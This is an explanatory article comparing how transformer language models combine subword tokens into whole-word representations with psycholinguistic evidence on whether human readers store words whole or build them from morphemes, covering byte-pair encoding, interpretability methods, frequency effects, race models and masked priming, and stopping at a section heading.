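# How transformers assemble whole words from fragments, compared with human word recognition

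## Tokens, morphemes and the methods used to study them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Common words are usually single tokens. Rarer words are split into fragments (tokens that cover only part of a word), and the splits often don't match the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. To predict what comes next, the model still needs a representation that works like the whole word, so its early layers have to combine the fragments, a process researchers call detokenization.

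Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have argued over a similar problem since the 1970s. A reader who meets "cleaner" might recognise it by finding "clean" and "-er" inside it, or might retrieve it as one remembered item. Comparing human readers with models is useful for understanding the models, and also for designing some safety monitors, which are systems that detect harmful or unwanted behaviour. These monitors read a model's internal activity instead of its text, so their designers have to decide which token of a split word to read, and at what depth in the network.

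### How text becomes tokens

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. Translation systems of the time typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for a preset number of merges. No merge crosses a word boundary. The final vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

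In the small word list that Sennrich and colleagues supply with their code, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A dot marks the end of a word. When pairs tie for frequency, the code uses the one that came first.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
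| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

After ten merges, "low" and "newest" are single tokens, while "widest" is split into wi|d|est (a vertical bar marks a cut between tokens) and "lower" into low|e|r. The token "est" happens to match the English superlative ending, but "wi" doesn't match any morpheme. The order of merges also affects which tokens form. The pair "we" occurs eight times at first, more often than "lo", but it never becomes a token because the first merge joins the second "e" of "newest" to the "s" that follows.

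A different training text produces different splits. Four merges learned from the list "low", "lowest", "newer", "wider" are enough to split the unseen word "lower" into low|er, where a grammarian would also split it. Sennrich and colleagues hoped for such splits because a translator can often translate a new word from its parts. Of 100 rare German words they sampled, for example, 56 were compounds. But they noted that some of their segments had no independent meaning, and the procedure chooses merges using only counts, not meaning.

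Real vocabularies split some words at morpheme boundaries and others elsewhere. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "trend|ing", which separates a verb from its ending. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives "un|h|appiness", which separates the prefix correctly but then cuts the first letter off "happiness". Vocabularies also differ between models, so a word that is whole in one may be split in another.

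### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token to a vector, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. The token "appiness" gets the same vector whatever comes before it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

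Each layer writes twice. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step before each part, the update is

$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l})$$

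The first line is attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. A single head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_{OV}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head calculates these weights from how well the vectors at the two positions match, and the weights for each $i$ sum to one. The learned matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from each position. An experimenter can therefore change which positions the head reads from without changing what it copies from them, or the reverse.

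The second line is the feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each output of the nonlinear function is a neuron. The formula contains no $j$ because the layer receives information about neighbouring tokens only through what attention has already added at its own position.

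After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. (Papers number layers differently. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, count from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second layer of the model.)

Because the sum runs over $j \le i$, each position can read only itself and the positions to its left. In un|h|appiness, the position of "un" holds a fragment that could also begin "unless" or "under". At "h" the possibilities narrow to words such as "unhurt", "unhealthy" and "unhappy". The model may already predict the right continuation there, but it has not yet received that text. The position of the last fragment, "appiness", is the first with access to all the letters of the word. Even there, attention must bring in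 information from the earlier fragments before the feed-forward layer can use it, because the initial vector for "appiness" is the same whatever precedes it.

A model can also have all the letters of a word without knowing that the word is over. The scheme of Sennrich and colleagues marks the ends of words, so the last fragment shows that the word is complete. The Llama 2 tokenizer marks the beginnings instead, so a fragment looks the same whether it ends the word or another fragment follows.

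### Reading and changing a model's internal vectors

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, divide the available techniques into observational ones, which read an internal state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change the state and measure the effect on the output. Observation yields only correlations, so a causal claim requires an intervention.

The oldest observational tool in wide use is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test whether layer 5 distinguishes singular from plural nouns, for example, a researcher collects the layer-5 vectors of many nouns, labels them, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding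 AI from the Inside*, say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is present and that a classifier can extract it, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that early studies mostly overlooked this distinction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal tests, partly because a classifier can easily pick up accidental correlations in vectors with so many dimensions.

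Other techniques turn an internal vector into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there, and gives a ranked list of tokens. This method is rough, because later layers may overwrite the top token and information the model relies on may never rank high. It also normally shows the token the model would predict next. Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know which word a vector currently represents, so they compared it with the input embeddings instead. Both versions can return only single tokens from the vocabulary, so neither can return a word that the tokenizer splits.

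*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) gets round this limit by using the model's own ability to write. The researcher copies a vector from one run and inserts it in place of a token in a second prompt, designed to make the model spell out what the vector contains. For split words, Kaplan and colleagues prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the vector of the last fragment standing in for the word. If the model writes "unhappiness", that one vector was enough to identify the word. The model cannot read the word from the original sentence, because the second run never receives that sentence. However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues concede, the second run can contribute knowledge, so the vector may not hold everything in the output. And although the method inserts a vector, it tests what a model can decode from that vector and does not show whether the first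 run used it.

Ablation, the bluntest of the interventions, removes a component's output to see whether the model performs worse without it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual replacements for that output: zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its value from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average somewhat more principled than zeros, since zero has no special meaning in the model. The weakness of both is that a component may carry several kinds of information at once, such as a sentence's language and its topic, and removing its output removes them all.

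Activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another run, is more selective. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved value inserted, and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any movement must come from information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information matters.

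The direction of copying determines what the experiment can show. Copying a value from a working run into a failing one tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Restoring the head's output alone does not bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron does. Corrupting any one of the parts breaks the completion, so the second kind of test finds them all. A word that depends on two fragments has the same structure, so a patching study that copies in only one direction can miss components the word needs. The second kind of test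 can also make a head look less important than it is, if another head takes over when the first fails.

Busigin and Pinter measure how well a model reassembles a split word with a score they call canonicity. They feed the model a word as a single token, then the same word in an artificial split such as ta|ble, and compute the cosine similarity between the vector at the last fragment and the vector of the intact word near the end of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because the score needs an intact version for reference, it covers only words that the vocabulary contains whole.

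### Words in the minds of readers

Linguists instead divide words into morphemes, the smallest units that carry meaning or grammatical function. "Cleaner" consists of the stem "clean" and the affix "-er". Affixes are morphemes that attach to a stem, either before it as prefixes or after it as suffixes. *Morphology and the mental lexicon*, by Embick, Creemers and Goodwin Davies, reports the textbook definition of a morpheme, which requires a constant form, a constant meaning and an arbitrary link between them. Many English examples don't fit this definition. The past tense is a "d" sound in "played", a "t" in "bent" and a change of vowel in "gave". The "-mit" in "permit", "commit" and "omit" recurs without a constant meaning. Few linguists would accept "appiness" as a morpheme, but these examples show that morphemes are themselves somewhat theoretical objects.

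The store of words in a person's memory is called the mental lexicon. Researchers can't patch a reader's neurons as they can patch a model, so much of the evidence comes from how fast people respond. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters and presses a key to indicate whether it is a word, while the experimenter records the response time and any errors. In a priming experiment, the participant first sees another word, the prime, and the experimenter measures whether it changes the response to the next one, the target. If people accept "clean" faster after "cleaner" than after an unrelated word, the difference is a priming effect. In masked priming, the prime appears too briefly for the participant to notice it.

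Priming is an intervention because the experimenter chooses the prime, so a difference in response speed is a causal effect. Researchers still have to infer what produced that effect inside the reader. "Teacher" and "teach" share a morpheme, but they also share letters and meaning, and Embick and colleagues note that either kind of overlap can speed a response even without a shared morpheme. Experiments therefore include comparison pairs that are similar only in meaning, such as "hit" and "kick", or only in form, such as "bail" and "boil".

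Researchers use these tools in an old dispute over whether the mental lexicon holds whole words, parts, or both. In full-listing theories, every word is stored, including "played". In full-decomposition theories, readers recognise every complex word through its morphemes. In dual-route theories, readers typically build regular forms such as "played" and store irregular ones such as "gave". Embick and colleagues object that "stored" is ambiguous. It could mean that "gave" is stored as one unanalysed item, or that "give" is combined with a past-tense feature and only the irregular form of that combination is stored.

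A language model stores some words whole by design, because every token has its own row in the embedding matrix and some words are frequent enough to be single tokens. A word split into several tokens has no row of its own, but Kaplan and colleagues suggest that models also hold an inner lexicon of words beyond the token vocabulary, which they compare to the mental lexicon. A human reader starts with the intact string and may or may not take it apart, while the model starts with pieces. The possible explanations are still similar. On reaching "appiness", the final fragment of "unhappiness", the model may retrieve something it has stored for the whole word, compute a new vector from the fragments, or do some of each.

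## Whether readers store whole words or build them from parts

Readers recognise common words faster than rare ones, and psycholinguists use this fact to test what the mental lexicon contains. The surface frequency of a word such as "likes" counts only that exact form, while its stem frequency is the total for "like", "likes", "liked" and "liking". Response time should depend on surface frequency if readers store "likes" as a whole word, and on stem frequency if they find "like" and then process the "-s", because all four forms would then use the same entry. Experimenters can separate the two effects by choosing pairs of words that match on one frequency and differ on the other.

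### Removing the affix first

Taft and Forster (1975) proposed the best-known theory of decomposition in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*. In their account, the reader strips off the prefix, looks up the remaining stem, and then checks that the two go together. Psycholinguists call this obligatory decomposition, because the reader follows the same steps for every prefixed word, however familiar. The stem doesn't have to be a word, so to recognise "persuade", the reader looks up "suade".

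Taft and Forster tested the idea with nonwords, which participants had to reject. Some, like "juvenate", were real words without their prefix, while others, like "pertoire", were missing first letters that weren't a prefix. Participants took longer to reject "juvenate", and Taft and Forster inferred that readers have an entry for it, which interferes with answering "no". Participants were also slower to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire", which both have a wrong prefix added. Another experiment used real words such as "vent", which is also a stem in "prevent" and "invent". People were slower to recognise such a word when it was more common as a stem than on its own. This makes sense if readers search their entries from the most frequent to the rarest, because they would find the stem first and have to discard it before reaching the word.

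As *Morphological Analysis in Sentence Reading* (1987) points out, the procedure also has a predictable drawback. A reader who strips prefixes before looking words up will strip the "re-" from "relish" and then fail to find "lish". Readers should therefore take longer to recognize words that only look prefixed.

Manelis and Tharp (1977) offered a different explanation for why readers were slow to reject some nonwords. Taft and Forster had compared stems such as "vive", from "revive", with fragments such as "lish", from "relish", after checking that the source words were equally common. But "vive" also occurs in "survive" and "survival", and on average the stems appeared more often in English text than the other fragments. Perhaps readers store any frequent string of letters, whether or not it is a morpheme. Byte-pair encoding builds its tokens in much this way, using only counts of how often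 strings occur.

Taft (1979) answered this in *Recognition of affixed words and the word frequency effect* by picking out pairs in which the stem was no more common than the other fragment. Participants took 794 milliseconds (ms) to reject "nihilate" and 693 for "tagonize", 772 for "bezzle" and 673 for "igrate", and 972 for "whelm" and 697 for "tures". The stem took longer to reject in each pair, as expected if readers build words from parts. But there are only a few items, and "whelm" is an old English verb that some participants may have known.

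The evidence from suffixes was less clear. If readers strip "-er" automatically, they should look for "sist" when they see "sister", and take longer to recognize it than "tester". Manelis and Tharp found no such difference. Taft objected that "tester" can mislead readers too, since "-er" is more often a comparative ending, as in "later", and they might first take the word to mean "more test". Taft also noted that people in Manelis and Tharp's experiment were slower to reject the nonword "desker" than "losker", which suggests that they had found "desk" inside it.

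But "garmer" delayed readers just as much as "desker", even though "garm" is only the beginning of "garment". Taft took this as support for a further proposal that readers look words up by their first syllable, defined partly by spelling and partly by morphology. On that view, readers find "like" under "lik". So even in the leading theory of decomposition, the piece readers look up need not be a morpheme.

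### Both frequencies matter

Taft then ran the frequency test. "Reproach" and "dissuade" each occur three times in the word count Taft used, but their relatives "approach" and "persuade" occur 123 and 17 times. If each pair shares an entry, "proach" has a frequency of 126 and "suade" a frequency of 20, so people should recognise "reproach" faster. Two more experiments tested inflected words in the same way. The table gives the average time for each group of 18 or 20 words, with one example from each.

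| Frequency that differed | Higher-frequency group | Lower-frequency group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stem (prefixed words) | "reproach", 747 ms | "dissuade", 794 ms | 47 ms |
| Stem (inflected words) | "sized", 558 ms | "raked", 607 ms | 49 ms |
| Surface (inflected words) | "things", 526 ms | "worlds", 561 ms | 35 ms |

Stem frequency affected response times when surface frequency was equal, as decomposition predicts. But surface frequency also affected response times when stem frequency was equal, as storage predicts. Sereno and Jongman (1997) say that the two results seem contradictory, and report that Burani, Salmaso and Caramazza (1984) also found both effects in Italian.

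Taft's solution was to have frequency affect recognition at two stages. Taft compared the lexicon to a library, with an index for locating books and shelves that hold them. To recognise "likes", the reader strips the "-s" and looks up the stem in the index, which is faster for a frequent stem. The reader then uses the full lexicon to confirm that "like" and "-s" combine, which is faster if the combination is common. Because the frequency of the combination is the surface frequency of "likes", a whole-word frequency effect can arise when readers put the parts back together, even if they never look up "likes" as a unit.

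This reply has been central to the defence of decomposition. It makes the theory much harder to refute, because a surface-frequency effect no longer counts against it, while a stem-frequency effect still supports it. Taft admitted that it was unclear what mechanism would make common combinations faster. The full lexicon in this account also contains every form of a word in some way, so the claim that readers don't store whole words applies only to the index.

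The surface-frequency result is also open to doubt. Alegre and Gordon (1999), in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, noticed that nine of Taft's 20 low-frequency inflected words were verbs made from nouns, such as "numbered", while none of the high-frequency words were. Readers may have recognized those nine slowly because they had to get from the noun to the verb and then to the past tense. The Italian result has a similar weakness. Burani and colleagues found no surface-frequency effect with Taft's procedure and obtained one only when they compared two forms of the same verb, such as "sentire" and "sentivi". Those forms have different endings, so the effect may arise because one ending is more common than the other.

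Taft's position seems to have changed. Embick and colleagues list Taft's work up to 2004 under full decomposition. Müller (2026), in *Words of a Feather Flock Together*, groups a 2023 work by Taft with theories in which readers can recognise a complex word either through its root or through its own entry.

### Finding the whole word first

In full-listing theories, such as Butterworth's (1983), the reader matches the letters to a stored whole-word form without needing to find a stem. Response time should then depend only on surface frequency, and readers should respond to "sized" no faster than to "raked".

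A plain list can't explain Taft's 49 ms difference. It can explain some other results if related forms are stored close together in the lexicon, an arrangement Alegre and Gordon attribute to Butterworth and others. Several priming studies have found that seeing "walked" first speeds up recognition of "walk" as much as seeing "walk" itself does. This could happen either because readers take "walked" apart or because reading it has already brought them to the right part of the lexicon.

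Giraudo and Grainger proposed that readers activate whole words before morphemes. *The Salience of Complex Words and Their Parts* (Giraudo and Dal Maso, 2016) describes the process. The letters activate every stored word form that might fit, and these forms compete. Meanwhile, each form sends activation to a unit that represents its family of related words, and this unit sends activation back. The first form to reach its threshold wins, and each form's threshold depends on its surface frequency. Common relatives strengthen the shared unit, which could also help a rare form, so a stem-frequency effect could occur without the reader looking up the stem first.

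Some of the evidence for this theory comes from masked priming. In French, Giraudo and Grainger found that a frequent derived word such as "amitié" (friendship) sped up recognition of "ami" (friend) more than the unrelated "amidon" (starch) did. Rarer derived words gave no such advantage, and the frequency of the stem made no difference. But Giraudo and Dal Maso counted only three studies of this kind, and their results were inconsistent.

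Results from ordinary lexical decision are also mixed. Giraudo and Dal Maso describe French experiments in which both stem and surface frequency affected suffixed words, but only surface frequency affected prefixed ones. That is hard to reconcile with the results for "reproach" and "dissuade", which are prefixed. In Dutch, stem frequency affected only words with a very productive suffix, one that speakers freely attach to new stems, and a later English study found the same dependence. If readers strip every affix by the same procedure, it isn't obvious why an affix's productivity should matter so much.

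A better argument for families of whole words is that people recognise a word faster when it has many different relatives, regardless of how often its stem occurs. Müller reviews evidence that only relatives close in meaning help. In Finnish, the number of relatives predicted response times to words such as "työ" (work) when only semantically related words were counted, such as the one for a wage treaty, but not when the count also included words like "urotyö" (heroic deed). Spelling matters much less. Irregular Dutch participles such as "gedacht" (thought), from "denken" (to think), benefit from their relatives even though the root is spelled differently. Removing "ge-" leaves "dacht", so a reader can't reach "denk" just by cutting off affixes.

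Those who think readers build words from parts can answer that family size affects what happens after the reader has found the word. Giraudo and Dal Maso themselves warn that the factors governing access to a word may differ from those that organise the lexicon.

### A race between the two routes

In dual-route theories, readers can use both procedures. Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani (1988) and Schreuder and Baayen (1995) developed influential versions. According to Alegre and Gordon, these theories generally assume that the whole-word route is usually faster, except for rare forms with very common parts. For instance, "cleans" is uncommon but "clean" and "-s" are common, so the reader recognizes the word sooner by taking it apart.

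The simplest way to write this down is as a race:

$$\text{response time} = \min(\text{whole-word time},\ \text{parts time})$$

In Schreuder and Baayen's version, the whole-word route gets faster as surface frequency rises, and the parts route gets faster as stem frequency rises. The parts route also takes a fixed extra time, called the parsing penalty, to work out the complex word from its root and suffix.

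Suppose, with invented numbers, that either route would take 700 ms for a frequency of one per million, that each doubling of the relevant frequency saves 20 ms, and that the parsing penalty is 60 ms. If four plurals all have stems with a frequency of 128, which is seven doublings, the parts time for each is 700 − 140 + 60 = 620 ms.

| Surface frequency of the plural | Whole-word time | Parts time | Response time |
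| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 680 ms | 620 ms | 620 ms |
| 4 | 660 ms | 620 ms | 620 ms |
| 16 | 620 ms | 620 ms | 620 ms |
| 64 | 580 ms | 620 ms | 580 ms |

Below a surface frequency of 16, the parts route wins and surface frequency has no effect. Above 16, the whole-word route wins, and a somewhat more frequent stem would no longer help. Without a penalty, the parts route would never lose, because stem frequency includes surface frequency and so can never be lower. With a penalty of 100 ms, the two routes would tie at a surface frequency of 4 instead of 16, and readers would retrieve more plurals whole.

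Real response times also vary from trial to trial, so the boundary between the routes is not sharp. Suppose each route independently takes either 600 or 680 ms, with equal probability, for an average of 640 ms. The response is slow only when both routes are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average response takes 620 ms. For words where the two routes take about the same time on average, each route is faster on some trials, and both frequencies should have an effect.

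Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, tested the race model on written Dutch words with the suffix "-en". They compared nouns that occur mostly in the singular, as "nose" does in English, with nouns that occur mostly in the plural, as "eye" does. When the singular was more common, people recognised it faster than the plural. When the plural was more common, recognition times for the two didn't differ. According to the race model, readers have to parse a rare plural, which slows them down, but can retrieve a common plural whole. Two experiments supported storage of frequent plurals, and the model's equations reproduced the pattern with essentially one adjustable number, the speed of the parts route.

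Parsing these plurals turned out to be slow. Baayen and colleagues attributed this to the suffix, because "-en" is mostly a verb ending in Dutch. A reader who sees it on a noun has to resolve the conflict first, and storing the whole plural avoids that delay. In a third experiment, they compared nouns with verbs, where "-en" is in its usual role. Surface frequency had a solid effect for nouns but none for verbs. How much readers store therefore seems to depend on how long it takes to parse a particular suffix. Reifegerste, Meyer and Zwitserlood (2017), in *Inflectional complexity and experience affect plural processing in younger and older readers*, later tested plurals in Dutch and German and found that the language's inflectional system and the reader's experience both affect how people process them.

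In English, Alegre and Gordon looked for the boundary that a race predicts. Earlier experiments had compared a group of frequent words with a group of rare ones, which can't show where an effect begins, so Alegre and Gordon varied frequency continuously. In their first experiment, 31 students responded to 66 inflected words with similar stem frequencies, between 99 and 122, and surface frequencies from 0 to 101. Over five experiments, surface frequency affected responses to inflected words only above about six occurrences per million, but it affected responses to words without affixes at every level. The absence of an effect for rare inflected words resembles the first three rows of the table above, and Taft's recombination step doesn't obviously explain it. The exact threshold is less certain, because surface frequency has also predicted response times for some sets of very rare complex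 words.

Müller cites Baayen, Wurm and Aycock (2007), who found that a more frequent root sped up responses to rare English words but slowed responses to common ones. A simple race can't explain the slowing, because if the faster route sets the response time, speeding up the parts route can't raise it. So the routes must interact. Müller suggests that once a reader has easy access to the whole word, the root mainly activates related words, which then compete with the whole word. Recombining the parts might also explain the slowing. When two words are equally common, the more frequent root appears in other combinations a larger share of the time, and the reader may need longer to settle on the right one.

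### Networks without stored morphemes

Plaut and Gonnerman (2000) and Baayen and colleagues (2011) reject the choice between stored words and stored morphemes. According to Embick and colleagues, this line of work attributes apparent effects of morphology to similarity in form and meaning. On this view, readers learn connections between form and meaning, and nothing in the system represents "-er" or "clean" as a unit.

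Müller explains a model of this type that takes groups of three letters as input and outputs a meaning. When the network is trained on "cat", the connections from the word's letter groups to its meaning grow stronger, and those from the same groups to other meanings grow weaker. Over many words, the network learns which letter groups go with which meanings. The letters of "walk" appear in "walked", "catwalk" and "walkman", always with a meaning related to moving around, so the network learns that connection well. This connection helps with a new or rare word containing "walk", which produces a stem-frequency effect. For a very common word, training has tuned the most influential connections to that word itself, which produces a surface-frequency effect.

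The most direct challenge to the race model came from Davis, van Casteren and Marslen-Wilson (2003), in *Frequency effects in processing inflected Dutch nouns*. They trained a network to turn the spelling of Dutch words into their meaning and inflection, and it reproduced the pattern of response times found by Baayen and colleagues with a single mechanism, rather than separate routes for storage and decomposition. The pattern depended critically on training the network with both uses of "-en", as a noun plural and as a verb ending. Both explanations therefore rely on the ambiguity of the suffix, which slows one of two routes in the race model and makes one set of connections less reliable in the network.

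Alegre and Gordon's threshold doesn't settle the question either, because a network theory they describe, by Bybee (1995), also predicts surface-frequency effects only above a certain level. In this theory, each word has connections to similar words and a strength that grows with its own frequency. Frequent words depend mainly on their strength, and rare words on their connections. The theory also predicts clearer effects for nouns than for verbs, because an English noun usually has two forms and a regular verb four, and more forms mean more competing connections. Baayen and colleagues found a difference in that direction in Dutch, but they attributed it to the effort of parsing "-en".

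Embick and colleagues argue that morphology involves more than similarity in sound and meaning. English uses the same verb form in "Mary laughed yesterday" and "if Mary laughed tomorrow", although only the first refers to the past. The same holds for "left", "sang" and "went", which have no common ending. In their view, these forms share an abstract feature that determines where the verb can appear in a sentence. This is a good reason to include such a feature in a description of English, but weaker evidence about how someone recognises the word "laughed" in half a second. A network that learned from whole sentences might also pick up the pattern without having the feature built in.

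### Testing the race on larger datasets

The most direct recent test is in *A tipping point in word recognition* (Müller, ten Bosch and Ernestus, 2026). The paper analyses response times from two large lexical decision experiments in Dutch, one with written words and one with spoken words. The difference could matter because a reader can usually see all of a written word at once, but a listener hears the stem before the suffix, much as each position in a transformer has access only to what is to its left.

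They fitted three statistical models to the data. In one, response time always depends on the frequency of the root, plus a parsing penalty. In another, it always depends on the frequency of the exact form. The last is a version of the race:

$$RT = C + \min(\beta_{\mathrm{form}} F_{\mathrm{form}},\ \beta_{\mathrm{root}} F_{\mathrm{root}} + \Delta p)$$

Here $F_{\mathrm{form}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{root}}$ are the two frequencies, the $\beta$ values measure how strongly each affects response time, and $\Delta p$ is the parsing penalty. $C$ covers everything else, including word length and the participant's usual speed. Root frequency is a slightly broader count than Taft's stem frequency. For "spoons", it includes "spoonful" and "tablespoon" as well as "spoon".

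Müller and colleagues tested three suffixes: the plural "-en", the verb ending "-t", and "-heid", which turns adjectives into nouns as "-ness" does in English. For "-t" and "-heid", the exact form explained response times best in both reading and listening. For spoken plurals in "-en", the root model and the whole-form model did best. The race model did best only for written plurals in "-en", the case Baayen and colleagues had developed it for. Müller and colleagues conclude that roots and whole forms both matter, but that a sharp switch between them is less plausible.

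The results for "-t" are a problem for the idea that readers always build regular verb forms from their parts. They also differ from the 1997 experiment, in which surface frequency had no effect on verbs in "-en". Müller and colleagues interpret the "-t" results as evidence that people retrieve these words whole. Taft's old objection to inferring storage from frequency still applies, since readers might be faster at combining stems and suffixes that often occur together. But anyone who defends decomposition this way would have to explain why the frequency of the root, which should speed up the first step, has so little effect.

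## How readers and tokenizers split words

Frequency effects are hard to interpret partly because an ordinary lexical decision reflects everything a reader does between seeing a word and pressing the key. Masked priming lets researchers concentrate on the earliest part of this process, because the prime appears for only a few hundredths of a second before the next word replaces it.

### A masked priming trial

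Lupker and Spinelli (2023), in *An Examination of Models of Reading Multi-morphemic and Pseudo Multi-morphemic Words*, describe a typical trial. A row of hash marks appears in the middle of the screen for 550 ms. The prime, such as "corner", then replaces it in lower-case letters for 50 ms. Next, the target, CORN, appears in capitals in place of the prime and stays for up to three seconds, or until the participant presses a key for "word" or "not a word". The computer measures response time from when the target appears.

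The hash marks before the prime and the target after it act as masks, and none of the 124 students in this experiment mentioned noticing any primes. Because the prime "corner" is longer than the target "corn", the target might not cover the prime's outer letters, so Lupker and Spinelli printed the targets in larger type between two arrows. Half the targets were invented words, so participants couldn't answer "word" every time.

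Each participant saw "corn" only once, half of them after "corner" and half after an unrelated word. On average, people took 705 ms to accept words like "corn" after an unrelated prime and 678 ms after a prime like "corner", a priming effect of 27 ms.

### Why "corner" speeds up "corn"

Lupker and Spinelli were repeating an experiment from *The broth in my brother's brothel* (Rastle, Davis and New, 2004), which compared three types of prime and target. In transparent pairs, such as "cleaner" and "clean", the words are related in form and meaning. In opaque pairs, such as "corner" and "corn", the prime looks like the target plus a suffix, but their meanings are unrelated. In form-control pairs, such as "brothel" and "broth", the prime also begins with the target, but the remaining letters are not an English suffix. The 2004 experiment used 62 participants and 50 targets of each type, and found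 priming of 27 ms for transparent pairs, 22 ms for opaque pairs and 4 ms for form-control pairs.

Shared letters can't explain the 22 ms, because "brothel" contains all of "broth" and barely helped. Shared meaning can't explain it either, provided the opaque pairs really are unrelated. Unlike "brothel", "corner" has an ending that works as a suffix in other words. Readers seem to have separated "corn" from "-er" before they knew whether the split made sense, because the meaning of "corner" would have given them no reason to split it.

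The effect of the false split doesn't last. According to *Morphological Processing as We Know It* (2012), researchers agree that when the prime is spoken, or shown long enough for people to see it (at least 70 ms), it speeds up responses only, or at least much more, for targets related in meaning. Researchers usually take this to mean that readers first split any word spelled like a stem plus a suffix, then abandon the split if the meaning doesn't fit. Psycholinguists call the first step morpho-orthographic decomposition. The idea comes from Taft and Forster's prefix stripping, but in current versions the letters activate entries for the stem and the affix without active stripping.

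### Form, meaning and suffixes varied separately

An earlier experiment with 36 ms primes had suggested the opposite. "Boldly" sped up "bold" more than "lately" sped up "late", and "hardly" didn't help "hard" at all, as one would expect if priming depended on shared meaning. Marslen-Wilson, Bozic and Randall (2008) tried to resolve the conflict in *Early decomposition in visual word recognition* by varying form, meaning and the presence of a suffix in one design. They asked 14 people to rate how similar pairs of words were in meaning, chose 24 pairs of each of six types, and tested 96 other people with primes lasting 36, 48 or 72 ms. In a later experiment they reversed the order, so that "arch" came before "archer". The table gives the priming effects in milliseconds.

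| Pair | Suffix | Related in meaning | 36 ms | 48 ms | 72 ms | Reversed, 48 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| scandal, scan | no | no | 14 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| archer, arch | yes | no | 21 | 23 | 35 | 20 |
| barely, bare | yes | partly | 28 | 29 | 43 | 17 |
| bravely, brave | yes | yes | 18 | 36 | 41 | 21 |
| attach, glue | no | partly | 11 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| accuse, blame | no | yes | 13 | 18 | 19 | 23 |

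In the original order, primes with a suffix saved 30 ms on average and the other primes saved 13 ms. Similarity of meaning made no reliable difference among the suffixed pairs, although meaning could have an effect this early, since "accuse" sped up "blame". "Barely" and "bare" are about as close in meaning as "attach" and "glue", but the effect averaged 33 ms for pairs like the first and 8 ms for pairs like the second.

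Form-control primes, such as "scandal" before "scan", sped up responses by 13 ms on average, just short of statistical significance, so shared letters may help a little in English even without a suffix. The raters judged pairs like "archer" and "arch" slightly closer in meaning than pairs like "scandal" and "scan" (average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a nine-point scale).

Marslen-Wilson and colleagues reversed the pairs to find out where the priming arises. If priming depended on the stored entries for whole words, "brave" should help "bravely" more than "arch" helps "archer", because only the entry for "bravely" plausibly includes the stem. The effects were almost identical, at 21 and 20 ms, which suggests that readers split the target by its spelling too. But this experiment provides little evidence about suffixes, because priming did not differ reliably across the six types of pair, and the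 largest effect came from "blame" and "accuse", which don't share a stem.

### Invented primes

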